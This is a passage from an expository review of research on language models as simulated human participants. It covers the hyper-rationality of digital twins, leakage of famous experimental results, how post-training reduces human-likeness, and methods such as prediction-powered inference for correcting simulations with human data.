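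The third example is a study of quantitative intuition, the ability to combine numbers with judgment. One question gave 1,323 people incomplete information about a problem and asked whether they would make a rough estimate. The researchers regarded estimating as the better answer, and 59.4 percent of people and all but one of the twins chose it. In an open question about a struggling company, 71.5 percent of people and 99.8 percent of twins used the data to form an explanation instead of just summarizing them.

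The twins were much better at reproducing how people described themselves. On a questionnaire about analytical thinking, people averaged 3.58 and twins averaged 3.57, and the correlation between their scores was 0.51. But people's questionnaire scores were not significantly related to their answers to the two problems, so a twin can accurately reproduce how analytical a person claims to be and still be wrong about how that person handles a problem.

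Peng and colleagues call this distortion hyper-rationality. The term covers both hyper-accuracy on factual questions and choices that are more strategic or consistent than people's. The twins showed it even though their prompts included each person's mistakes on cognitive tests and an instruction to allow for human limitations. Across all 19 studies, the twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, as one would expect if the model's default answers resemble those of a well-informed person.

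### Decoys and defaults

Rational choices can be harder to recognize when the question is about preferences. Suppose a store sells a $100 printer that prints 10 pages a minute and a $150 printer that prints 20. If the store adds a $170 printer that prints 18, nobody should buy it, because the $150 printer is cheaper and faster. But adding it tends to make the $150 printer more popular, which is called the attraction effect. The compromise effect occurs when the store instead adds a $220 printer that prints 30 pages a minute, and the $150 printer gains buyers because it is now the middle option.

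Peng and colleagues tested both effects on 501 people with newly written choices between printers, televisions and phone plans. In another study, with 600 people, they tested the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option applies if one does nothing. One task involved choosing a green energy supplier and the other registering as an organ donor.

The effect sizes in the table are logistic regression coefficients. A positive coefficient means the effect was in the expected direction, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

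| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction effect | 0.18* | −0.24 |
| Compromise effect | 0.06 | −0.54* |
| Default effect, green energy | 0.50* | 0.14 |
| Default effect, organ donation | 0.09 | 0.92* |

The missing attraction effect fits hyper-rationality, since a consistent shopper would ignore the inferior printer. But the twins also chose the target option much more often than people did overall, which left less room for a decoy to increase its share. The compromise result is even weaker evidence, because people as a group did not show the effect either, although those who took longer to answer did. The twins' negative result need not be irrational, as some of them may have preferred the added option.

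The twins differed from people in both tests of default effects. For organ donation, the researchers used the exact wording of a famous 2003 study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. When being a donor was the default, 88 percent of twins stayed registered, compared with 61 percent of people, whose choices barely depended on the default. For green energy, the twins did not show the clear default effect that people did.

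Peng and colleagues attribute this contrast to leakage. The organ donation study appears in many articles and textbooks, so a model can reproduce its result without simulating anyone. The energy task, which they call novel, is a slightly modified version of a 2008 experiment with different company names, so it is less familiar but not entirely new. The tasks also differ in subject. Twins tend to give socially desirable answers, which could have made them more willing to donate, and we can't separate this explanation from leakage with only one pair of tasks.

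In 2021, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported that people become more selective about sharing false political news after rating the accuracy of an unrelated headline. Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,003 people and amusing headlines, such as one about a stolen gold toilet. Rating accuracy first widened the gap between people's willingness to share true and false headlines by an insignificant 0.05 points on a six-point scale. For their digital twins, the gap widened by 0.61 points. The twins behaved more like the participants in the published study than like the people they were meant to simulate.

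Leakage is again only one possible explanation. People may share a headline because it is funny, whether or not it is accurate, and a model may underweight that motive.

These results show why famous experiments are a poor test of simulation. A model can reproduce a famous result because it predicts people well or because it has learned the published result. A test can distinguish the two only when people depart from the published result, as they did with organ donation and with the findings that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2, or when no result has been published.

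Experts may not notice such errors either. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the effects in five of the experiments. The 95 percent confidence interval of their average prediction contained the true effect in all five experiments for the human participants, but in only two for the twins.

### Why earlier twins looked better

Two earlier projects reported much more encouraging results. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) describes twins built from two-hour interviews instead of questionnaires. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that the project interviewed 1,052 people and that the twins reproduced their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

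Toubia and colleagues reported a similar figure, 88 percent, for the Twin-2K-500 twins. They left the classic experiments and the pricing questions out of the prompts and asked GPT-4.1 mini to predict the answers. Its accuracy was 71.72 percent. When people answered the same questions again at least two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers with 81.72 percent accuracy. The 88 percent is the model's accuracy divided by theirs.

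Such ratios can mislead because random answers to the same questions were 59.17 percent accurate, which is already 72 percent of the human figure. The twins closed only 56 percent of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency. Toubia and colleagues also did not compare these twins with ones given only demographics, so they could not tell how much the other answers contributed.

The interview project also reported much higher correlations than the average of 0.20 in the 19 new studies. But it calculated them across all the questions one person answered, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated them across all the people who answered one question. An invented example shows how much this matters. Ann and Bob rate three statements from 1 to 7, and their twins give the same answers as each other.

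| | Ann | Bob | Both twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents should look after their children | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| I enjoy meeting new people | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Stealing from a neighbor is acceptable | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Across the three statements, the twins' answers correlate at 0.98 with Ann's and 0.94 with Bob's. But because the twins' answers are identical, they don't show who enjoys meeting people more, and the correlation across people counts as zero for each statement. Twins can score well on the correlation across statements by reflecting that nearly everyone approves of caring for children and disapproves of theft. The correlation across people measures whether they capture differences between people, which is the reason for building a separate twin of each person.

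Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, calculated both kinds of correlation on the Twin-2K-500 data. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than those from random answers. Correlations within each person were medium to large. The interview-based twins may still be better than those built from questionnaires, but the published numbers aren't enough to tell. The interview data are not public, and Peng and colleagues point out that nobody outside the project can check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey questions.

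In classic experiments where different groups saw different versions of a question, the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced only six of the ten effects that people reliably showed. One failure involved anchoring, in which an arbitrary high or low number influences people's estimates. The twins showed anchoring when they estimated the height of the tallest redwood tree. But when asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, 98.8 percent of them gave the correct number, 54, whatever the anchor was.

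Leakage therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a famous effect. The training text contains both the finding that anchors influence people and the number of African countries, and in this case the correct number determined the answer.

### Other models and settings

Peng and colleagues repeated the 19 studies with GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, and with a version of GPT-4.1 they had trained further on the Twin-2K-500 records. None performed significantly better than the original GPT-4.1, and Centaur, the model trained on human choices, did worse. This suggests that the original results don't just reflect the limitations of GPT-4.1, which is no longer a leading model.

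Changing the settings made little difference. Lowering GPT-4.1's temperature from 0.7 to 0 raised the average correlation to 0.232, the highest of any version, and accuracy to 0.752. A summary of each person, about a tenth as long as the full record, worked almost as well. For example, it replaced the 44 answers to one personality test with five scores and their percentile ranks.

Zhang and Ma tested other models, some of them newer, on the 16 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500. Overall accuracy stayed between 67.8 and 72.0 percent, about the same as GPT-4.1 mini's, but the number of human results reproduced ranged from 5 for Gemma-4-31B-it to 11 for DeepSeek V4-Flash. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore lead a researcher to different conclusions about which effects exist.

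The excessive rationality was more consistent. One task asks people to predict a series of random events in which one outcome is more likely than the other. The best strategy is to predict the more likely outcome every time, but only about 30 percent of people choose it. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the twins chose it with every model.

Another question describes a flu that kills 10 percent of the people who catch it and a vaccine that prevents the flu but kills 5 percent of those who take it. About 45 percent of people refuse the vaccine. In the original test with GPT-4.1 mini, 4 percent of twins refused it. Zhang and Ma report refusal rates from 0.2 to 9.4 percent for five other models.

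## The same experiments before and after assistant training

Nearly all the digital twins ran on post-trained models, and many researchers blame post-training for the twins' excessive accuracy. They think that rewarding a model for correct and helpful answers erases the mistakes it learned from human text. The crowd experiment's results from successive GPT models could not settle whether this is true, but researchers can compare the same model before and after post-training in families such as Qwen, Llama and Olmo, whose developers release both versions.

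Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, using a new dataset called Psych-201. It has 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments, which other researchers contributed after a public call. The experiments cover many topics, including learning, risky choice, memory, moral judgment and language. Each entry is a plain-text transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions. In one transcript, the participant is told to press E if a compound word exists in English and R if it doesn't, and presses R for "bunkpunk" and E for "bloodshed".

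The researchers gave a model the transcript up to each human response and recorded the probability it assigned to that response. The models did not write any answers of their own.

### Negative log-likelihood

The score for one response is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the person's actual response. The score is 0 when p is 1 and rises without limit as p approaches 0. The average over all responses is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better.

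Suppose ten people get the same offer, and seven accept it while three reject it. The table shows how four invented models would score.

| Model's probability of "accept" | Score if a person accepts | Score if a person rejects | Average for the ten people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 1.20 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

A model scores best when its probability equals the human share. The model in the last row favors the right option but scores worse than a coin flip, and even worse than the model that favors the wrong option, because it assigns almost no probability to rejection, which three people chose. A model that is nearly certain of a puzzle's correct answer is penalized in the same way for every person who gets the puzzle wrong.

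### What post-training changed

Binz and colleagues calculated Cohen's d between each base model's scores and those of its post-trained versions in every experiment, then averaged the results. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, made the fit worse by d = 0.11. Training in step-by-step reasoning made it worse by 0.14, and training to process images by 0.07.

These average effects are small, as even a d of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a randomly chosen score from the post-trained model was worse than one from the base model 53 percent of the time. However, the base model did better in almost every direct comparison.

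The averages also don't show how much post-training distorts any single experiment. Many tasks in Psych-201 involve learning from rewards, where there is no fact to recall. The model also always sees what the person has done so far, information that a synthetic participant in an ordinary study never has. Both features probably make the effect of post-training smaller than it would be for a factual question, such as the melting point of aluminum.

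The gap has grown in newer models. For instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, it was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models' fit improved over the same generations, so a decline in the base models does not explain the growing gap.

Post-training reduced the fit in every area of psychology, most of all in reasoning and psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model, as a model of human language, should be especially good at predicting how people judge words and sentences, and that any further training makes it worse at this. For reasoning, they suggest that a base model may learn from text the shortcuts that lead people to typical mistakes, and that rewarding correct solutions in training then overwrites them. The reasoning explanation fits the bat-and-ball results, where newer models no longer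 gave the intuitive wrong answers, but Binz and colleagues did not test either explanation directly.

A simpler explanation, that post-training only makes a model more certain, can't fully account for the worse predictions. In the example above, the models in the first and last rows both favor "accept", so both correctly predict seven of the ten people and differ only in confidence. Sharpening the probabilities in this way would worsen the negative log-likelihood without lowering the share of correct predictions. But Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models also had a lower share of correct predictions in experiments with a fixed set of options, so post-training must have changed which option some models favored. Greater certainty could still be part of the cause. The leading explanation predicts that the newly favored options were the correct ones, but this result doesn't show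 that.

Format also affected the results. Post-trained models normally receive their input inside a chat template, which marks who is speaking. The researchers left the template out because every family of models fitted people better without it. With the template, the models' fit to people would have dropped further after post-training.

### Why choosing the best answers changes the mixture

Rewarding good answers can make a model less human even if people wrote every answer and made every judgment, as Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, show mathematically. Developers commonly train a model to earn a high reward, based on people's preferences, while staying close to the model they started from. The ideal result of this training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

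new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The constant β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose 60 percent of people would answer a question briefly and 40 percent thoroughly, and a model reproduces this split exactly. If readers' preference for thorough answers triples the weight of those answers, the ratio changes from 60:40 to 60:120, and the model answers thoroughly 67 percent of the time. An equally strong preference for brief answers would make it answer briefly 82 percent of the time. Both changes move the model away from how people answer. A model that starts with a perfect match keeps it only if the reward is equal for all answers.

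Assistant training could in theory make a model that starts out unlike people more like them, but only if the reward happens to measure exactly what the model lacks. Yuan and colleagues found no consistent sign that it does in three human preference datasets.

They also tested the idea by training Qwen and Llama models on answers that people wrote and voted on in online forums. Models trained with more weight on the preferred answers assigned lower probabilities to new human answers than models trained with equal weight on every answer. The same happened when they gave the unpopular answers more weight, and when they shuffled the weights at random. The drop in probability therefore came from the uneven weighting and not from which answers readers preferred.

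The leading explanation for why post-training makes models less human is that it rewards correctness. Rewarding politeness or thoroughness would also distort the mix of answers a model gives, which may be why models answer too uniformly on questions of taste as well as questions of fact.

### Personal details and past behavior

Many researchers try to restore human variety with persona prompts. Binz and colleagues tested this on individuals. They put a short interview before each transcript, in which the participant stated their age, gender, nationality and education, and sometimes a clinical diagnosis or answers to questionnaires. These details made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (a slight loss) to d = 0.02. They didn't help noticeably even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

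This was a hard test for personas because the transcript already showed how the person had behaved. Someone's last 50 choices may predict the next one better than their age does. In a typical synthetic study, the model has only the description, so personal details could matter more there. Still, the test shows that these details don't undo the effect of post-training.

Behavior in a different task is more informative. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people, each assigned six of 12 tasks. They trained a language model to predict what a person would do in one task from what that person had done in another.

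The next table shows the negative log-likelihood for people who were not in the model's training data. In both columns, the model's only information about each person's behavior came from a different kind of task.

| | Choosing between uncertain rewards | Social decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.883 | 1.181 |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 1.278 | 1.530 |
| Centaur | 0.828 | 1.204 |
| Cross-Centaur | 0.787 | 1.160 |

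The gains from this training were modest, but they depended on giving the model the right person's earlier behavior. The second row also supports the finding that reasoning makes predictions of human choices worse. The effect is much larger here than the small average in Psych-201.

### Training on human choices

Centaur, the third model in that table, shows that further training can also make a model more humanlike. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201, which contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. The training adjusted the model only for its predictions of what people did, not for its predictions of the surrounding instructions. It left the original parameters unchanged and added 0.15 percent more.

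On people left out of the training, the negative log-likelihood fell from 0.58 to 0.44, meaning the geometric mean probability assigned to a person's actual choice rose from 56 to 64 percent. The researchers report this improvement as d = 0.20, so the losses from ordinary post-training probably amount to a few percentage points. Centaur also predicted choices better than specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments that compared them.

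The improvement carried over to experiments that were not in the training data. That data included no logical reasoning problems, but on questions based on the American law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, where lower is better. On the new tasks in Psych-201, the fit improved by an average of d = 0.28, with a standard error of 0.10. Post-training therefore helps or hurts the fit depending on whether it rewards the answer a person gave or the best answer. Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that for written answers, training directly on human replies brought back more of the variation between people than persona prompts did.

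Centaur still did poorly as the basis for digital twins, and a model that predicts the next choice well won't necessarily behave realistically over a whole experiment. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a task in which a person repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. One pays out 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and halfway through the odds swap. People usually repeat their last choice, so a program that always predicts a repeat will be right on most trials. But if the same program plays the game, it stays with one machine even after the swap.

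When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play, it sometimes behaved much like that program. In some runs it kept choosing the first machine after the swap, and in others it seemed to choose at random. An ordinary Llama model predicted individual choices less well than Centaur but adapted to the swap more realistically. The comparison data for this task came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people.

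In a second task with human data, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not. This conflicts with the result from Centaur's developers, whose own simulation of the task showed human-like exploration and an average reward of 54.1, close to people's 52.8. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur showed the opposite of hyper-accuracy, making considerably more errors than people.

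The test in which the model plays by itself is more relevant to synthetic participants, because they involve no earlier choices by a real person that could keep the simulation close to human behavior.

### When post-trained models predict people better

Base models don't always have the advantage. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models, mainly on games with several rounds, such as bargaining over a sum of money that loses value each round. It measured how well the probabilities each model gave to the possible moves at each decision correlated with what people did. The table shows how many pairs each type of model won, excluding pairs without usable predictions.

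| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Bargaining, first round only | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Games played only once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-trained models predict what people should do. In a game played once, that is a reasonable guide to what people actually do, since their choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. Over several rounds, people take revenge, return favors and build reputations, and the base models predicted this behavior better than the post-trained models did.

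The lottery result may be compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that models expect people to be too rational, because that finding applied to models that reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, the models in that study followed expected value less closely than people did, so a push toward rational choices could bring their predictions closer to people's actual choices. Because the comparison uses correlation, a post-trained model can also score higher even if its answers vary far too little.

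### Questions on which people agree or disagree

The amount of disagreement among people also matters, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, found. SimBench is a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, from opinion polls and personality tests to moral dilemmas and gambles. It measures error by total variation distance, which for a question with two options is simply the gap between the predicted and actual share choosing one of them. The score compares this with the error of an even split:

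score = 100 × (1 − model's error / error of an even split)

The benchmark scores models by comparing their error with that of an even split. If 70 percent of people say yes, an even split is off by 20 points. A model that predicts 60 percent is off by 10 and scores 50, while one that predicts 90 percent is off by 20 and scores 0. (In practice, the benchmark uses the even split's average error across each dataset.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, scored highest of the 45 models, at 40.8.

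Hu and colleagues then compared 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, grouping the questions by the normalized entropy of the human answers. On questions where people largely agreed, instruction tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a two-option question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. The base models did better on the most divisive questions.

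A statistical analysis separated two opposing effects of instruction tuning. The tuning made the predicted answers less spread out, which subtracted 1.74 points on average. Its other effects added 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. The researchers attribute the 6.46-point gain mainly to better understanding of instructions.

Centaur's training improved the Llama 3.1 70B base model's score from 1.2 to 8.5, while ordinary instruction tuning instead improved it to 16.6. The instruction-tuned version did best where people agreed, but Centaur, like the base model, did better the more people disagreed.

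These results can't be read as effects of training alone, because the two kinds of model answered in different formats. Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities for each option directly, but asked the instruction-tuned models to write down what percentage of the group would choose it. They had good reason to do this, because the instruction-tuned models' scores dropped sharply, in many cases far below zero, when based on probabilities. But much of the 6.46-point benefit could therefore come from asking for percentages. If every model had been scored on its probabilities, instruction tuning would often have looked harmful overall.

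The percentages also show that post-training hasn't erased a model's knowledge of human error. One of the 20 datasets contains questions with right answers, such as which pair of words has the same relationship as "letter" and "word". Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 57 on it, well above its overall score, so it could estimate fairly well how many people would choose each option, including the wrong ones. By contrast, when post-trained models answer such questions in the role of a person, they tend to give the correct answer every time.

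### Emulating people or estimating their answers

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that researchers have been confusing two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as one person at a time, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model directly states how a group's answers would divide. The team tested both tasks on three pairs of models, using 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 American survey.

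For emulation, each model answered every question 100 times in free text, without being given the answer options. Another model then matched the replies to the options, and a human checker agreed with 74 percent of a sample of these matches. The table shows the average total variation distance between the models' answers and the real ones, for the general public and six groups, including Republicans and Protestants.

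| | Emulation | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.458 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.372 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.223 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 0.427 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.142 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.271 |

Base models were much better at emulation, and post-trained models were better at estimation in two of the three pairs. When post-trained models emulated people, their replies were 8 to 14 times as similar to each other as the base models' replies, measured by shared word pairs, even with the temperature raised to 1.5. The post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while the base models shrank them to about 70 percent of it.

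However, the base models' emulation errors are about the same as the error of an even split, and the models clearly beat it only on a second measure, which gives partial credit for answers close to the right one on the scale. The smallest errors in the table come from post-trained models that estimated the result directly, in line with Jang and colleagues' result for GPT-4o. A researcher who needs only the distribution of answers should therefore probably ask for it directly. Emulation is necessary when the study needs individual replies, for instance to analyze what people write or how they respond to each other.

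Nobody outside the companies can check whether this also holds for the strongest models, because their developers don't release the base versions.

### Base models and the requested format

Base models are also harder to use because they often don't follow the requested format. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' study, between 79 and 87 percent of the base models' replies were usable, depending on the model. If the unusable replies differ systematically from the rest, excluding them will bias the results.

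Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with an unfinished line of computer code that had a blank for the decision. With this ending, the base models assigned about 90 percent of their probability to the permitted answers. With plainer endings, they assigned less than 10 percent, and the researchers could not use the results. The base models outperformed the assistant-trained models under every wording that produced enough data. Using a base model therefore makes the answers less like an expert's but even more dependent on how the prompt is laid out. The base models that chose answers in the census questionnaire by letter rather than content are an extreme case of this dependence.

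*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* suggests a tandem in which a base model writes several possible replies and a post-trained model picks one without changing its wording. In tests on conversations, from Reddit threads to travel bookings, this gave the best overall combination of accuracy and variety. But picking the best reply gives some human-like answers more weight than others, which is also how preference training distorts the mixture. To avoid this, the post-trained model would have to reject replies only for being off topic, not for being wrong.

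## What the distortions do to research conclusions, and how to check for them

A synthetic study can go wrong even when most of its individual answers look sensible, because researchers draw conclusions from differences, spreads and correlations. The first few examples below use invented numbers to show how the distortions affect those quantities.

### How distorted answers become wrong conclusions

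Suppose a health agency tests a leaflet about antibiotics. Half of the people who haven't read it know that antibiotics don't kill viruses, compared with 65 percent of those who have. A study with about 170 people per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The agency simulates the study first, and 99 percent of the synthetic participants answer correctly in both groups. The simulated effect is zero because the scores leave almost no room for improvement. With 1,000 runs per group, the 95 percent confidence interval extends less than one percentage point either way, which seems to rule out the real effect of 15 points. More runs would narrow the interval further but wouldn't correct the estimate.

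Too little spread inflates Cohen's d, and the inflated figure can ruin the plan for a study with people. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by half a point, both in people and in a simulation. With a human standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.33, but with a synthetic one of 0.3, it is 1.67. Researchers often use an expected effect size to decide how many people to recruit. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people per group is roughly:

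n = 15.7 / d²

A sample-size calculation based on the human figures gives about 140 people per group, while one based on the synthetic figures gives about 6. With 6 per group, the human study would have less than a 10 percent chance of detecting the effect, and any significant difference it did find would typically be at least 2 points, about four times the real one. For GPT-3.5's scarf and coat, where d is 9.25, the same formula gives about 0.2 people per group.

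Less extreme errors can also leave a study with too few participants. GPT-4 predicted effects about twice their real size in the American survey experiments. Doubling the effect size, d, divides the planned sample by four, so a study that needs 140 people per group would recruit 35 and have less than a 30 percent chance of detecting the effect.

Averaging over option orders can hide opposite effects as well as opposite answers. If a message raises synthetic voters' support for a policy by 20 points when "agree" comes first and lowers it by 20 when "disagree" comes first, the average effect is zero, even though the message changed support under both orders.

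Errors that cancel out in the overall average can still distort a comparison between groups. Hullman and colleagues use the example of a researcher who asks whether donations depend on political affiliation. Suppose supporters of one party give $20 on average, and an equal number of supporters of the other give $24 on average. If a model's estimates are $2 too high for the first group and $2 too low for the second, the overall average is right, but the estimates show no difference between the parties. Errors in the opposite direction would double the difference from $4 to $8.

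That second pattern seems common in opinion research. In a Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. High accuracy on individual answers doesn't prevent such errors. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model labeled 90 percent of cases correctly, yet an estimate based on its labels was biased by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

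### What the prompt leaves unsaid

In an experiment with people, changing a price doesn't change the shoppers' incomes or what they paid last week. A simulated shopper has only the income and purchase history that the model infers from the prompt, so changing the price can change those too.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated this with 40 supermarket products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price. They asked GPT-4o mini to fill in what the customer had paid for the product last time. When the current price was higher, the model gave a higher past price, a higher price for a competing product, and more days until the expiration date. These details probably do vary with price in real stores, but they shouldn't when an experimenter sets the price at random. A simulated customer who sees a doubled price is in effect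 also in a more expensive store, where the price doesn't seem so high.

Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, and asked 991 Americans the same question. People bought less as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. A company that trusted the simulation might raise a low price in the hope of selling more.

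Stating the missing details in the prompt can reduce the distortion, but it can also introduce a new one. Demographic personas made the curve more realistic but didn't fully correct it. When the prompt for Coca-Cola also gave a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought Coke whenever it cost the same or less and never when it cost more. Including the competitor's price kept the model from inventing one, but it also made that price far more important than it would be in a store, where shoppers are often less attentive. In another test, Gui and Toubia increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30 in steps, and the error first fell and then rose.

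One explanation for the problem is that the prompt is ambiguous. "The product costs $8. Would you buy it?" could be about what happens when someone sets the price to $8, or about what customers do in places where it happens to cost $8. These questions have different answers, so even a perfect model can't answer both correctly with the same reply.

Their solution is to describe the experiment to the model. The prompt explains that the price was drawn at random from a range and that the customer saw only one price. Researchers usually hide such information from human participants, who might otherwise try to give the answers the researchers want. Giving it to the models reduced the error by between 1 and more than 60 percent, depending on the model. The table shows the average gap between the simulated and real probability of a purchase for GPT-4o mini. Gui and Toubia gave some versions extra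 training and tested them on types of products left out of the training data.

| | Prompt hides the design | Prompt describes the design |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Trained on human answers, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Trained on human answers, design described | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Describing the design helped in every row, but training on human answers helped much more. Without that training, the better prompt was still off by 40 percentage points on average. The two prompts also assign the model different roles. The first tells it that it is a customer, and the second that it is an expert in predicting customers. Since post-trained models are often better at estimating people's answers than at playing the people themselves, some of the improvement may come from the change of role.

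### One study, 252 versions

A careful researcher might have chosen many prompts other than Gui and Toubia's. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins measured how much results vary with such choices. The first of its two studies used data from 85 people who had answered questions about their belief in a just world, one where people get what they deserve, and about their gut feelings toward Black and white Americans.

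Cummins tested nine models at several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, 28 combinations in all. He ran each combination with three amounts of demographic information (none, some or extensive) and three ways of asking the questions (all at once, one scale at a time or one by one), which made 252 versions of the study. The correlation between the two scales was 0.26 in people but ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 in the simulations, so a researcher could have reported a strong positive relationship, a negative one or none.

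Small changes altered the result. With extensive demographics and one question at a time, GPT-3.5 gave correlations of 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18 at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Randomness in the model's answers doesn't explain the overall range, because the versions at temperature 0 covered all of it.

The human benchmark is also uncertain because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins split them into random halves, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and the simulated correlations typically differed from the correlation in a half by 0.26. It is therefore hard to say which version was best, but the choice between them matters just as much, because they all simulated the same 85 people.

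The second study repeated an analysis by Argyle and colleagues, in which a model predicts one of a person's survey answers from the others. The analysis tests whether the predicted answers are related to each other in the same way as the real ones. Argyle and colleagues' GPT-3 data had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins tried 66 versions of the analysis with newer models and 500 respondents. The 53 versions that produced enough usable answers had correlations with the human pattern ranging from 0.23 to 0.84.

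Researchers can't assume that the settings that worked best in one study will work well in another. GPT-3.5 Turbo with full personal information and a temperature of 1.5 did best in the second study but ranked in the bottom third in the first. Liu and colleagues, who rebuilt 12 classic experiments, found a similar inconsistency within a single benchmark. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a detailed backstory raised its agreement with people from 0.50 to 0.67 in studies of individual judgment, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 in strategic games.

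One way to choose settings is to find the ones that best match half of the human data and test them on the other half. Cummins tried this with both datasets. In the dataset with 500 respondents, the match for the best settings fell only from 0.88 to 0.80. In the dataset with 85, the best settings were off by less than 0.01 on the first half and by 0.38 on the second. An almost perfect match with a small human sample can therefore be luck.

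### Judging by resemblance

Most tests of synthetic participants measure how closely they resemble real ones. If a model reproduces enough known results, researchers may then use it in a new study that has no human data. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation and argue that it can't guarantee that the new study's results are valid.

They describe two conditions for replacing human answers outright. The first is that the model's training text contains none of the tasks the researcher wants to generalize to. Otherwise, the model's success on the known tasks may be weak evidence of how it will do on the new ones. Researchers can rarely check this condition for commercial models, and they rarely work around the problem by using new materials. Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues reviewed 53 studies and found only one that compared models with people on novel scenarios.

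The second condition is that the model's errors don't affect the quantity the researcher wants to estimate. The donation example doesn't meet this condition, even though the model's average is correct. Researchers need human answers to the new questions to confirm this condition, and if they had enough of those answers, they would not need the simulation.

### Correcting a simulation with human data

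The alternative is to collect some human data in every study and use them to correct the model. In a method called prediction-powered inference, the researcher surveys a sample of people and has the model predict the answers of those same people. The model also predicts the answers of a much larger group who weren't surveyed. The corrected average is:

corrected average = human average − λ × (model's average for the people surveyed − model's average for the larger group)

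Suppose 100 people rate a policy from 1 to 5, and their average is 3.4. The model's predictions for them average 4.0, and its predictions for 10,000 others average 4.1. With λ = 1, the corrected average is 3.4 − (4.0 − 4.1) = 3.5. The model's predictions average 0.6 points too high for the people surveyed, but this error cancels out if it is about the same in both groups. The correction uses only the 0.1 difference between the two predicted averages, which suggests that the 100 people happened to be slightly less favorable than the larger group.

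The number λ sets the weight given to this information. With λ = 0.5 the result is 3.45, and with λ = 0 it is the human average alone. Researchers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise. If the predictions are uninformative, λ should be close to 0, and the estimate should be about as precise as the human average alone.

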